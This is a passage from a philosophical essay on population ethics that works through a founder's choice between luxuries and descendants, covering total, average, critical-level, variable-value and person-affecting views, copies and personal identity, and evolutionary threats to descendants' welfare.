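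The average view becomes even stranger under uncertainty. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* starts from the tiny probability a person might give to solipsism, the hypothesis that nobody else exists. Suppose the founder appears to live among 100 billion people and can either give one unit of welfare to each of 1,000 strangers or keep one unit. If the other people exist, giving raises the average by one hundred-millionth of a unit. If only the founder exists, keeping the unit raises the average by a whole unit. If we rank actions by expected average welfare, the founder should keep the unit whenever the probability of solipsism is above about one in a hundred million. According to the paper, we must give up the average view, pair it with a special theory of decisions under risk, or accept a new argument for egoism.

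### A level that new lives must reach

Critical-level views add up people's welfare, as the total view does, but subtract a fixed amount *c* for each person. The value of an outcome is *N* × (*Q* − *c*), and the total view is the case in which *c* is zero. A new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *c*.

The hundred existing people appear in all three outcomes, so subtracting 100*c* for them doesn't affect the ranking. Family beats Estate if what the new lives add is more than the founder gives up:

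10,000 × (12 − *c*) > 990.

Family is better than Estate if *c* is below about 11.9, and Mixed is better than Estate if *c* is below about 10.9. Between these figures, the order from best to worst is Family, Estate, Mixed. Above 11.9, Estate is best. The ranking depends mainly on whether a life at 12 is good enough to add value. The founder's sacrifice has little effect, since 990 units spread over 10,000 people is about a tenth of a unit each.

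If a million people lived before, the average view also switches between Family and Estate when their average welfare is 11.9. Mogensen explains this using a result of Tarsney and Thomas. When there is a large population that a choice can't affect, the average view ranks the alternatives roughly as a critical-level view would, with *c* equal to that population's average.

Greaves describes the difficulty of choosing a level. If *c* is 1, a large enough population with lives at 1.1 is better than Family, and we are close to the Repugnant Conclusion again. If *c* is 13, each of Family's good lives counts as −1, so creating all 10,000 makes things worse by 10,000, while creating ten people at −50 makes things worse by only 630. A high level therefore leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, and as the level rises, even better lives count as bad additions.

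Apart from avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, a positive critical level appeals to some philosophers because it favours long lives. On the total view, one life at 10 is exactly as good as two lives half as long at 5 each, but with a positive *c* the longer life is better. This could matter a great deal if a founder used short-lived copies. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run by emulated human minds, in which copies that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. Such brief lives would probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so a future full of them could be wonderful on the total view but catastrophic on a critical-level view.

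A milder version replaces the single level with a range. *Population Ethics* describes one form of this view, on which an outcome is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 10, Family and Mixed are both better than Estate. If it runs from 0 to 15, Family is still better than Mixed, but neither Family nor Estate is better than the other, and they aren't equally good. This approach can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, but with the wider range it doesn't settle whether the founder should hope for luxuries or a family.

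### Extra people who add less and less

Adding one good life to a world of ten people may seem to matter more than adding one to a world of 100 billion. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) set out principles that fit this thought and argued that they often give more attractive results than either the total or the average view. Greaves puts views of this kind in the form *Q* × *g*(*N*), where *Q* is average wellbeing and *g* rises with the number of people, *N*, but more and more slowly towards a ceiling. Extra people therefore count for nearly as much as on the total view when the population is small, but when it is very large, value depends almost entirely on the average.

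For example, let *g*(*N*) = *N*/(*N* + *K*), which reaches half its ceiling when there are *K* people. If *K* is 10, Estate scores 18.1 and Family 12.0. If *K* is 1,000, Estate scores 1.8 and Family 10.9. Family scores higher whenever *K* is above about 67. The ranking therefore depends on how soon extra people stop adding much value, and it's hard to think of any way to find out where on the curve that happens.

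Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, proposed a similar formula, which he called number-dampened total utility. He accepted the Repugnant Conclusion and thought the total view was right for impartial comparisons, so he didn't offer the formula as the truth about which outcomes are better. But he allowed that people might choose to be partial when their own interests were at stake.

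Spears and Stefánsson ask what happens when we fit such views to a realistic future. They begin with *Q* × *N*^*α*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. With *α* at 0.5, the founder's case gives scores of 199 for Estate, 1,104 for Mixed and 1,204 for Family. This formula has no upper limit, so with enough people it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but it is easy to calculate with. In a large population, adding a life makes things better only if its welfare is more than (1 − *α*) times the average.

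Adding a professor in a rich country today, whose life is better than almost anyone else's now, surely doesn't make the world worse. But if humanity has a long and very good future, the average welfare over all of history might be three times the professor's. Then *α* must be at least two thirds for adding the professor not to make the world worse. With that value, about 32 million people at 0.1 are better than 1,000 people at 100. If the average is five times the professor's welfare, *α* must be at least 0.8, and about 5.6 million people at 0.1 are better than the same 1,000 people.

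A curve with a ceiling has a similar problem. Suppose that 10 trillion people will ever live and that their average welfare is ten times that of a modest but good life. Adding one such modest life avoids making things worse only if *g* is still climbing steeply at 10 trillion. Because the curve gets flatter as the population grows, it must have climbed at least as steeply before that, so its height at 10 billion is at most about a tenth of its height at 10 trillion. So 10 trillion people at any positive level of welfare, however low, are about as good as 10 billion people with ten times the welfare, or better.

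The argument relies on an optimistic guess about the future, as Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge, but it still raises a problem for these views. If the curve has already flattened, they rank new lives much as the average view does, and how well the ancient Egyptians lived matters again. If it hasn't, they rank some large, drab populations above much smaller and happier ones, which they were meant to prevent.

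### One happy person

The Repugnant Conclusion spreads welfare over as many people as possible. A writer on an online forum has described the opposite extreme under the name of the *Solipsist Repugnant Conclusion*. A person, B, builds a superintelligent AI and turns the whole solar system into a computer that simulates a long succession of very happy experiences for a copy of B. The copy would be lonely without company, so the computer also simulates other people's behaviour, but nobody is conscious behind it. The argument has seven premises:

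1. A faithful simulation of a person is worth no less than the original.
2. Simulating an experience takes a tiny fraction of the energy needed to have it in the ordinary world.
3. It is possible, and cheaper, to simulate other people's responses to B without simulating their inner lives, and B need never notice.
4. The best outcome is one with the greatest sum of happiness.
5. Simulating one person is cheaper than simulating two, because it takes a smaller program.
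6. Simulated people need not tire of good things, so giving one person the same experience twice is worth as much as giving it once to each of two people.
7. People may favour their own experiences, or those of the people they love, over everyone else's.

The first six are supposed to show that the happiest possible simulation contains a single person, who lives for as long as possible. The permission to favour oneself then allows that person to be B. The writer thinks dropping this permission wouldn't help much. The simulation would then have to contain whoever needed the fewest resources to be happy, and that could still be B.

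The argument that one person is best depends mostly on three premises: only the sum of happiness matters, one person can enjoy any amount of happiness without tiring of it, and supporting one person takes fewer resources than supporting more. The first two imply only that it makes no difference whether the same total happiness goes to one person or a trillion. The argument needs the third to conclude that one person is best, and its author is particularly unsure of that premise.

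The doubt is justified, because a program's length is different from the energy needed to run it. Running one mind for two thousand years should take about as much energy as running two similar minds for a thousand years each. A second, different mind needs its own description, but this uses resources only once. If each description used a billionth of the solar system's resources, including a million different people would reduce the simulation's happy hours by only 0.1 per cent. Almost any reason to want more than one person would outweigh such a small loss.

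Making companions unconscious to save resources is also less beneficial than it seems, because on the total view a friend who enjoys the conversation adds welfare of her own. Leaving out her inner life increases total welfare only if the same resources would produce more happiness in B.

The total view therefore ranks this future at most slightly above one with many happy people. Its alternatives do much worse. Suppose the 120,000 units that Family's descendants have between them all went to one new person, while the hundred existing people stayed at 10.

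| View | 10,000 descendants at 12 | One descendant at 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 121,000 | 121,000 |
| Average | 11.98 | 1,198 |
| Critical level, *c* = 5 | 70,500 | 120,495 |
| Variable value, *Q* × √*N* | 1,204 | 12,040 |

The same pattern holds for any fixed positive sum of welfare. The average view, every view with a positive critical level and every variable-value view of Hurka's kind imply that it is better to divide that sum among fewer people. The features that stop these views from ranking a huge population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, happier one also count against large populations of happy people.

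The single happy person resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, a being who gets more happiness from any resources than everyone else would lose by giving them up. Parfit thought the Monster was a poor test of the total view, because nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than ours. B's copy is easier to imagine, because its life could consist of a great many hours like our own best ones. But perhaps we can't imagine what it would be like to remember a billion years of them.

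The argument's author dislikes the conclusion and suggests why. People may have come to care about equality because it keeps them from fighting over prizes that only one of them can win. Here, everyone who could be B would have a reason to cut corners on AI safety or go to war. This danger would justify agreeing in advance that nobody may try, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong if B got there peacefully and left Earth untouched. The author still finds that outcome unfair and possibly a waste. The author also suspects that variety may have a value of its own, which none of the formulas in the table includes.

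## What do person-affecting views say?

The formulas in the last section all imply that a new person's welfare makes an outcome better, at least when the life is good enough. Many people doubt that it ever does. If the founder chooses Estate, the 10,000 descendants never exist, so nobody misses out on a good life.

The philosopher John Broome describes a couple who could have a child whose life would certainly be good, but who stay childless because they think their own lives will go better that way. Few people would think they act wrongly. The good life the child would have had seems to give them no reason to have her, not even one outweighed by their own good. Broome (2005) calls this the *intuition of neutrality*, and shares it. Its best-known statement is Jan Narveson's (1973), in *Moral problems of population*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy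 people."

### Whose happiness goes up

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) argued for neutrality about creating happy people. Critics of utilitarianism used to object that it would oblige us to have as many children as possible, so long as their happiness exceeded their misery. Narveson replied that utilitarians must always be able to name the people whose happiness an action changes.

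Narveson imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian who hears the announcement will be any happier. He thought the same was true of having a happy baby. The parents may become happier, but that is an indirect effect. The baby doesn't become happier than she was, because she didn't exist before.

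If one outcome can be better than another only by being better for someone, and existing can't be better for a person than never existing, then adding a happy life can't in itself make an outcome better. According to Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the usual argument for the second premise is that if existing were better for a person, never existing would have been worse for them, and nothing can be worse for someone who doesn't exist. Greaves and Cusbert argue that this argument fails.

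The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, but admitted he wouldn't know how to argue with anyone who disagreed. Narveson thought this was because there was no moral question to argue about. In his view, we can like big populations the way we like big cities. He compared having children to making promises. We ought to keep our promises, but that doesn't mean we should make as many as we can.

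Narveson's 1967 theory derives duties only from effects on *other* people. The other 99 people have a welfare of 10 in Estate, Family and Mixed alike, so on this theory the founder has no duty to choose any of them. The decision is morally like Narveson's example of whether to eat a candy bar. Estate is the *best* outcome only on a view that also counts the founder's own gain.

### Which people count

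Person-affecting views fully count the welfare of some people but not of others, whom they treat as extra. *Presentism* counts only people who exist now. *Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. *Actualism* counts everyone who ever exists in the actual world, so who counts depends on what we do.

For each view, the table adds up the welfare of the people who count under that view. A person adds nothing to the total for an outcome in which they don't exist. This assumes that none of the new people in Family would also exist in Mixed.

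| Whose welfare counts | Estate | Family | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who exist now | 1,990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who will exist whatever the founder chooses | 1,990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone who ever exists, if the founder chooses Estate | 1,990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone who ever exists, if the founder chooses Family | 1,990 | 121,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone who ever exists, if the founder chooses Mixed | 1,990 | 1,000 | 111,000 |

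On presentism and necessitarianism, the new lives add nothing, so Estate is better than Family by 990, the founder's gain. The margin would be the same even if every descendant had a welfare of a million. But Estate may not be the founder's best option for the people who count. If the founder's 990 units went to the other 99 people instead, each would gain 10 and the total would be the same. Since money usually benefits people less when they are already rich, sharing the fortune would probably be better than both Estate and Family.

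Presentism and necessitarianism agree here because the hundred existing people are also the only ones who will exist in all three outcomes. They would disagree if a machine were going to produce 5,000 particular people from frozen embryos next century, whatever the founder did. Necessitarianism would then give the founder a reason not to poison those people's water, but presentism would not.

People who will exist whatever we choose may be rare. The blog post *Person-affecting views may be dominated by possibilities of large future populations* (2019) explains that almost any action on Earth soon changes which children are conceived, through chains of small effects. For most of our decisions, necessitarianism then treats most people born in the distant future as extra people, whose existence depends on what we choose.

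Actualism doesn't help the founder decide, because either choice turns out to be the best one once it is made. If the founder chooses Family, the 10,000 count and Family was the best choice. If the founder chooses Estate, they don't count and Estate was the best choice. When the lives would be miserable, either choice can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the founder would gain 5 units by creating a man who would live at −50. If the founder doesn't create him, only the 5 units count, so the founder should have created him. If the founder does create him, his misery counts too, so the founder shouldn't have.

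A fourth view, *comparativism*, looks at two outcomes at a time and treats anyone who exists in only one of them as extra. This seems sensible, but it can go round in a circle. Suppose the founder has three options:

| Option | Founder's welfare | Child's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | does not exist |
| Neglected child | 11 | 1 |
| Cherished child (the same child) | 9 | 12 |

Neglecting the child beats having no child, because the founder gains a unit and the child is extra. Cherishing her beats neglecting her, because she exists in both outcomes and gains 11 while the founder loses 2. But having no child beats cherishing her, because the founder gains a unit and the child is again extra. *Population Ethics* lists circular rankings among the standard objections to person-affecting views. Some comparativists respond with separate rules for which options are permissible when there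 are more than two.

The result that Estate beats Family also depends on the assumption that good new lives can't make up for a loss to someone who counts. Thornley calls views of this kind *hard*. On *soft* views, we are never required to create good lives, but we may create them if they are good enough, even if existing people lose something as a result. A soft view could let the founder choose Family, since 10,000 people gain good lives and only the founder loses anything.

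### Descendants who owe their lives to the choice

Family and Mixed both score 1,000 on the first two views, even though each new person in Family is a unit better off than each new person in Mixed. They tie because the new people in Mixed would not exist in Family, so none of them could have had a better life there.

Parfit called the general difficulty the *non-identity problem*. Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* illustrates it with people in the twenty-second century who walk to work and read by candlelight because we used up the world's resources. They can't complain that we should have saved some for them, because if we had lived more frugally, different couples would have had children at different times, and these people would never have been born.

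Suppose the founder can have descendants now, at a welfare of 2, or spend twenty years building schools and hospitals and then have different descendants, at a welfare of 12. If the founder doesn't wait, the descendants will still have lives worth living, and waiting would only have given better lives to other people. It's hard to see what complaint they could make on their own behalf, though they might feel cheated when they learn about the schools the founder could have built.

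Most of us still think the founder should wait. *Wide* person-affecting views try to explain why by pairing people in one outcome with different people in another, as if each pair were a single person. *Narrow* views pair people only with themselves. In Thornley's example, we can create Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or a different person, Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. Narrow views permit either choice, but wide views require us to create Healthy.

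On a wide view, each of the 10,000 people in Mixed has a counterpart in Family who is one unit better off, so Family is better than Mixed by 10,000 units. The total and average views also rank Family above Mixed. But the wide view doesn't favor Family over Estate, because the new people in Family have no counterparts in Estate.

Pairing becomes awkward when the founder chooses in two steps. Thornley uses this kind of case against wide views in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Suppose the founder first decides whether to have a child at welfare level 2, and some years later whether to have another at 12. A simple wide view allows the founder to have the first child, since her life is good, and to decline to have the second, since nobody has to create good lives. But the same view forbids having only the first child if the founder chooses between the two at one time. To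 forbid it in the two-step case as well, the view would have to make the later decision depend on what the founder did years before.

A simpler response is that a choice can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, it is better that whoever is born lives well. This gives up the idea that every moral complaint must belong to somebody, at least when we are choosing between different new people. The concession is plausible, but it raises the question of why good lives should make an outcome better when they replace worse lives but not when they add to the population.

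The founder can use the non-identity problem to answer complaints only from people who wouldn't otherwise have existed. The excluded people are already alive, so their complaints need a separate answer.

### Miserable lives and happy ones

If the welfare of extra people doesn't matter, their suffering doesn't matter either. On this view, a founder who earned a penny by creating 10,000 people in agony would have improved the outcome. Hardly anyone accepts this, so most defenders of neutrality treat misery and happiness differently.

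In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends what philosophers call the *procreation asymmetry*. On this view, if we can foresee that a child's life would be too miserable to be worth living, we have a strong moral reason not to have her, but foreseeing that her life would go well does not by itself give us a moral reason to have her.

Narveson tried to derive something similar from the logic of duties. The duty to relieve suffering, for example, requires us to relieve the suffering of any person who is suffering. A couple with no children can't violate this duty toward a son, because they have no son. If they knowingly have a son with a painful and incurable disease, there is someone whose suffering they could have prevented. A duty of this form can be broken only if the person exists, so one way to satisfy it is to make sure that nobody exists.

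Frick's account also makes our reasons conditional. If someone is going to exist, we have reason to make sure that her life goes well, but that isn't a reason to create her. Similarly, you shouldn't make a promise you know you will break, but you don't have to make one just because you know you would keep it.

The comparison with promises explains why the founder isn't failing the 10,000 by choosing Estate. It is less convincing when a population contains both happy and miserable people. Keeping 999 promises doesn't make it all right to break the next one, so if lives are like promises in this respect too, happy lives can't make up for miserable ones.

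*Population Ethics* illustrates this point with a world where nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a very rare disease makes a few lives not worth living. Suppose that one in a thousand of the founder's descendants has the disease and a welfare level of −12. If only bad lives count, the ten who are ill contribute −120 and the other 9,990 contribute nothing. It would then be better to create none of them, even if the founder lost nothing by creating them. Every large population will contain some people whose lives go terribly, so on this simple version of the asymmetry, it would be better if humanity had no future.

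One can avoid this by saying that happy new people can offset miserable ones but never give us a reason to create anyone. The founder would then be free to create all 10,000, as long as this made nobody else worse off. I think this is the most reasonable form of the asymmetry, but it's odd that happiness could make up for misery and still never make creating people better than creating no one.

### Heyd and the founder's wishes

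According to the asymmetry, the founder has no reason to create new lives just because they would be good. In *Genethics*, the philosopher David Heyd (1992) looks for a reason in the value those lives could have for people who already exist.

Heyd begins with a disagreement between G. E. Moore and Henry Sidgwick about two worlds that nobody will ever see, one beautiful and one ugly. Moore thought the beautiful world was better, while Sidgwick thought that nothing could be good apart from human existence. Heyd sides with Sidgwick and holds that anything good must be good *for* someone, because it serves that person's needs, wants, interests or ideals. This doesn't make value a matter of opinion, since clean water is good even for people who have never thought about it.

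Heyd argues that if value depends on people in this way, their existence can't itself be valuable. He compares human beings to the metre rod in Paris, which sets the standard of length and so can't be measured by it. Creating people is therefore good neither for them nor for the world. In his reading of Genesis, creating humanity was good for God, who wanted his image to fill the world. Through their children, human parents gain a kind of vicarious immortality, a chance to finish what they started, and an extension of themselves.

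On Heyd's account, creating people can do good only by gratifying the wishes of people who already exist. Critics of the founder complain that Family exists to gratify one such wish, the founder's wish to live on through others.

Whether Family is better than Estate depends on what the founder's welfare includes. If the 10 units in Family already cover the founder's satisfaction at having descendants, Estate is better by 990. But Heyd counts people's ideals as well as their comforts. A founder who knowingly gives up 990 units to have descendants presumably cares more about them than about the luxuries, and if we give that ideal enough weight, Family is better.

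Now suppose the other 99 have died and the founder is the last person alive. Nobody else's interests remain, so the founder's wishes settle the matter. Heyd thinks people have no duty to keep the human race going, because there is nobody they could owe it to. The later article *Divine Creation and Human Procreation* argues that a world without humans would lack any value. But if every loss must be a loss for someone, the empty world that follows the founder's death isn't a loss, so its lack of value doesn't give the founder a reason to have children.

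Thornley describes a case that makes hard person-affecting views difficult to accept. Everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless one person accepts the small pain of a scratched finger. On these views, that person should not scratch the finger, however many wonderful lives are at stake. On Heyd's view, too, a last survivor who didn't care about the future would have no reason to scratch it. Heyd can reply that people usually do care, since the impulse to have children is strong. This makes the case unlikely, but it doesn't explain why we would think badly of a survivor who let humanity end to avoid a scratched finger.

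Once a child exists, her wishes count as well as the founder's. She may want friends, a partner and children of her own, and she may not want to be one of 10,000 people who look alike.

If the other 99 are alive, they may want descendants too. Let *w* be what each of them would gain from having some, and let *f* be what the founder would gain from having the whole future rather than a hundredth of it. For existing people, Mixed is better than Family if 99*w* is greater than *f*. If *w* is 5, for example, *f* would have to be more than 495 for Family to be better. Mixed is also better than Estate if *w* is more than 10, even if the founder gains nothing from having a share. The original example gives the 99 the same welfare in every outcome, which in effect sets *w* at zero.

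So a person-affecting view can favour Mixed over Family even though the new people in Mixed are worse off. The total and average views can do this too, but they also count the 10,000 units by which Family's new people are better off, so *w* must be large enough for the others' wishes to make up for that difference as well.

Existing people may also need a younger generation for practical reasons. If nobody new is born in Estate, the last hundred people will grow old with no one to nurse them or grow their food. Narveson thought there might be a duty to have children when the existing population would otherwise suffer. A founder who spent everything on luxuries could violate that duty, though not in the original example.

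### When a copy counts as survival

The new people discussed so far would all exist in addition to the people who already do. This is less clear for copies of the founder, because the founder might live on as a copy who remembers being the founder.

Parfit held that what matters in survival is a set of psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or continuing to hold a belief. He called these direct links *connectedness* and overlapping chains of them *continuity*. An old woman may remember nothing from when she was five, but a chain of memories links her to that child if she remembers being thirty and at thirty remembered being five.

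In one of Parfit's cases, a scanner destroys his body while recording it, and a machine on Mars builds a molecule-for-molecule replica with all his memories and plans. Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival. In a second case, an improved scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks to his replica by videophone, and the replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit thought his prospects were still about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted that this was one of the cases where his view was hardest to believe.

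Thornley uses another of Parfit's cases, in which a person divides. Surgeons can put each half of Anna's brain into a replica of her body, producing two people, Lefty and Righty. Both remember her life, and her stream of consciousness continues unbroken into both of theirs. If Anna doesn't split, her life will have a welfare level of 80. If she does, her welfare will be 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty will have 100 each afterwards.

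If Lefty and Righty are extra people, only Anna's own welfare counts, which is 80 units if she doesn't split and 70 if she does, so she shouldn't split. But if only Lefty had survived the operation, Anna would have had 70 units followed by another 100, which looks much better for her than 80. It can hardly be worse if Righty survives too. As Parfit asked, how could a double success be a failure? A person-affecting view that forbids the split therefore seems to forbid something that is better for Anna, the only one of the three who existed beforehand.

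The same reasoning greatly changes the founder's total. Suppose the founder has 10 units of welfare and makes 10,000 copies, each with 12. If we count the copies' welfare as a benefit to the founder, the founder gets 120,010, compared with 1,000 in Estate. If the new people were ordinary descendants with the same welfare, the founder would get 10. A view that ranked Family below Estate by 990 with ordinary descendants would rank it above by 119,010 with copies, simply because the copies remember being the founder.

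This result is uncomfortable for anyone who adopted a person-affecting view to avoid crowds of barely good lives. If we sum the copies' welfare, 1.3 million copies at 0.1 each are better than 10,000 at 12 each. Thornley calls a similar result *Repugnant Fission* and finds it about as implausible as the original Repugnant Conclusion. Each copy also remembers a time when life was much better, which makes the outcome harder to welcome, though you could object that the drab copies are at least good for the founder, who gets so many of them.

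A natural compromise is to divide the founder's concern among the copies, so that each of 10,000 copies counts for one ten-thousandth. All the copies together would then add only 12 units to the founder's life, and Estate would be better by a wide margin.

Thornley argues against this with a second version of Anna's choice:

| Outcome | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | does not exist | does not exist |
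| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If only Lefty existed, the unequal split would give Anna 10 and then 90, for a total of 100, which is better than 80. Adding Righty, whose life is also good, shouldn't make Anna worse off. The equal split is better still, because its total is higher and evenly shared. Yet if Lefty and Righty count for half each, the equal split is worth only 70, so Anna should refuse it.

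Dividing concern gives even stranger results when the copies suffer. Suppose Lefty alone would live at −100. Anna can add Righty at −10, but Lefty will then drop to −180. The average rises from −100 to −95, so this would count as an improvement for Anna, even though Lefty's suffering nearly doubles and Righty suffers too.

None of this forces us to count the founder's copies, because Lefty and Righty each have half of Anna's brain, while a copy built from a scan has none of the founder's. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain, or an unbroken stream of consciousness, can agree that Anna benefits from splitting and still regard the copies as new people with the founder's memories. Parfit thought the physical link didn't matter. If he was wrong, the copies are extra people and Estate is ahead again.

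Thornley has some sympathy for a more sweeping argument. Once we know every physical and psychological fact about a copy, whether the copy *is* the founder may be an empty question, which we can settle only by choosing how to use the words. If so, the answer shouldn't determine whether 10,000 good lives are worth 120,000 units or nothing. Someone who holds a person-affecting view could value psychological connections instead of identity, but would then need to say how much each connection is worth.

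### Later copies and ordinary children

*Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) considers how population ethics would change if the degree of psychological connectedness mattered instead of personal identity. The founder might then have a strong interest in a copy's first years and very little interest in its last years.

Suppose a copy lives for 60 years after the scan and gains 0.2 units of welfare a year. If its connection to the founder fades evenly from full strength to nothing over 40 years, only 4 of its 12 units count. Ten thousand copies would still provide 40,000 units, and they would outweigh the 990 units even if only 1 per cent of their welfare counted. The founder's own future luxuries should get the same discount, since the founder will also change over 40 years.

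Copies of copies are a harder case, because someone made a thousand years from now, at the end of a long series, may remember nothing of the founder's life. An unbroken chain of memories and intentions still links the two, so the founder survives in that person if continuity is what matters. But if what matters is connectedness, which requires direct links such as shared memories, the founder has no more reason to care about the distant copy than about a stranger.

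It also matters when the founder makes the copy. Parfit imagined an old man about to die whose replica has lived apart from him for forty years. Parfit thought the replica's survival was better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. When the replica was new, it could have finished the book the man was then writing, but it knows nothing about the book on his desk now.

Velleman goes further and thinks that even a recent replica lacks the connection that matters, which is being able to think of another person's experiences as "mine" because you have inherited traces of them. The replica inherits traces of everything up to the scan, but neither person can remember what happens to the other after it. On this account, the founder has the right connection to a future copy before the scan and loses it afterwards.

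A founder deciding whether to be scanned tomorrow could therefore count the copies as a benefit. A sixty-year-old founder who makes copies from a scan taken at twenty could not count them as a benefit, or at least not to the same degree, because they would remember the founder's youth but none of the forty years since.

If being copied benefits a person, the founder could extend that benefit to everyone by scanning all hundred existing people and making a hundred copies of each. If each copy has a welfare of 11, the copies would have 110,000 units in total, compared with 120,000 if they were all copies of the founder. Adding up the benefits favours copying only the founder, but giving fairness any substantial weight would favour copying everyone, since each existing person would gain 1,100 units instead of one person gaining all 120,000.

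These calculations count each copy's welfare as a separate benefit. If two copies have exactly the same experiences, it isn't obvious that the second adds any value.

Ordinary children have none of the right connections. A daughter may have her father's chin and temper, and she may even finish his book, but she can't remember writing the first half. She learns about his childhood from his stories, as anyone else could. The same is true of a clone who grows up without the founder's memories. Parents can still want what Heyd calls "vicarious immortality", and getting it may be good for them. But a daughter's happiness doesn't become her father's just because he wanted a daughter, so a person-affecting view can't count the 10,000 lives in Family as more life for the founder.

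## Would the descendants have good lives?

The example stipulates that each of the 10,000 people in Family has a welfare of 12. An actual founder would have to make their descendants' lives go that well, and some who want descendants wouldn't try.

### Three founders with the same fortune

Three people could each spend a whole fortune on descendants with different aims. One might want as many descendants as possible, and another might want them to be happy. The third might want them to be loyal or useful, and worry about their unhappiness only when it interferes with their work.

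Suppose each founder has 33,200 units of resources to share equally, and that half a unit is enough to keep a person alive and able to have children. As in the earlier example about crowding, a person with *r* units has a welfare of 10 ln *r*.

| Descendants | Resources each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.32 | 12.0 | 120,000 |
| 12,200 | 2.72 | 10.0 | 122,000 |
| 20,000 | 1.66 | 5.1 | 101,000 |
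| 30,000 | 1.11 | 1.0 | 30,000 |
| 40,000 | 0.83 | −1.9 | −75,000 |
| 66,400 | 0.50 | −6.9 | −460,000 |

The founder who cares only about numbers picks the last row, which has 66,400 lives. These lives are worse than the ones in the Repugnant Conclusion, because they aren't worth living.

The founder who wants happy descendants stays near the top of the table. The futures in the first two rows would both be good to live in, and choosing between them means deciding whether 2,200 more people are worth a loss of two units to everyone else.

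How well the third founder's descendants live depends on the work they do. Racehorses and pit ponies both existed for their owners' use, but the racehorses lived far better. Descendants may need a quiet house and a good education to compose symphonies in the founder's honour, but not to applaud them.

Most people who want children want them to be happy, but it's hard to feel the same concern for the 66,400th descendant. Someone who wants a big family, or a name that survives, can still easily want that descendant to exist.

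### What evolution would keep

Even if the founder wants happy descendants, the branches of the family that have the most children will gradually take over, as in Crawford's model of competing groups.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how evolution could eliminate much of what makes life enjoyable. Natural selection preserves enjoyment only if it helps creatures reproduce. Bostrom suggested that much of what we prize, such as humour, music and dancing, may have evolved partly because it impressed potential mates and allies. Those pleasures could disappear if people found ways of impressing others that took fewer resources, or if impressing others no longer brought an advantage. In one of his scenarios, people are still conscious but do nothing except work. In another, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient software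 modules, until nobody in the flourishing economy is conscious.

A small reproductive advantage is enough for a rare trait to become common. Suppose that 99 per cent of the founder's family love music and 1 per cent don't care for it, that children take after their parents, and that those who don't care for music raise 2 per cent more children. They would reach half the population after about 232 generations, or roughly 7,000 years, and more than 99 per cent after 500 generations. If the descendants were software and could copy themselves once a day, 232 generations would take less than eight months.

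Starting from a single founder doesn't prevent this, because mutation, the shuffling of genes in reproduction, and differences in upbringing would soon produce variation for selection to act on.

In *On Evolved Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know plainly that what they value is having more descendants. Humans today have a jumble of habits and desires that led their ancestors to have children, but few people want descendants in the abstract. A simple goal is easier to pursue in unfamiliar surroundings than a collection of old habits. Hanson expects the same of artificial descendants as of biological ones, and of whole communities if they reproduce as units.

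Hanson argues that governments only redirect selection pressure. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who are good at influencing that government, and if an autocrat decides, selection favours people who are good at pleasing the autocrat. If a founder gave out permission to have children as a reward, the descendants would, over enough generations, become skilled at pleasing rulers.

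Making a way of life popular wouldn't protect it either. Hanson imagines someone whose actions are spreading the colour purple. If the other traits and habits that lead her to promote purple are dying out, and purple doesn't help them, purple will eventually decline too. Likewise, a founder could get the whole family singing, but the singing would still fade if singers had fewer children.

The descendants might still be happy. A woman who wants great-grandchildren more than anything may also enjoy the rest of her life. Bostrom's scenarios are the greater threat to welfare, because in them either enjoyment disappears or no one is left who could feel it. But both Bostrom and Hanson reason from selection, so a lot depends on whether joy puts people at a reproductive disadvantage. If cheerful people work better and raise healthier children, selection will keep them cheerful. Hanson adds that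 there may be stable arrangements in which pursuing reproduction also serves other values, though he suspects they would be hard to maintain.

### Control over who has children

A founder with secure control could prevent traits from affecting how many children people have. For example, if every couple raised exactly two children, the musical and unmusical branches would stay the same size on average.

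The rule would have to cover everybody, because one ship of people eager to have children could get out of reach and found a population that outgrew all the rest. There must also be no rivals outside the family who grow faster and can take its resources. Hanson thinks a civilisation could stop its own evolution only with a strong central government, and only until it met expanding aliens.

If the officials who enforce the rule can be bribed or charmed into allowing a third child, selection will favour descendants who are good at bribery and charm. The rule also has to last, because the damage in the musical example takes thousands of years. The founder would have to live that long or find successors who still cared about the descendants' happiness.

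Hanson doesn't think stopping evolution is worth it, since a civilisation that keeps its old values in a changing universe risks slow decay. A founder could reduce that risk by letting people change nearly everything except the link between their traits and the size of their families. The founder might lack the judgement to decide which changes to allow.

Still, concentrated control has an advantage here, because a single founder doesn't need to get millions of independent people to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in Forethought's essay that evolutionary forces could determine the future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view, because people might collectively fail to act on it. But a founder with the power to protect the descendants' happiness could also make them whatever the founder likes.

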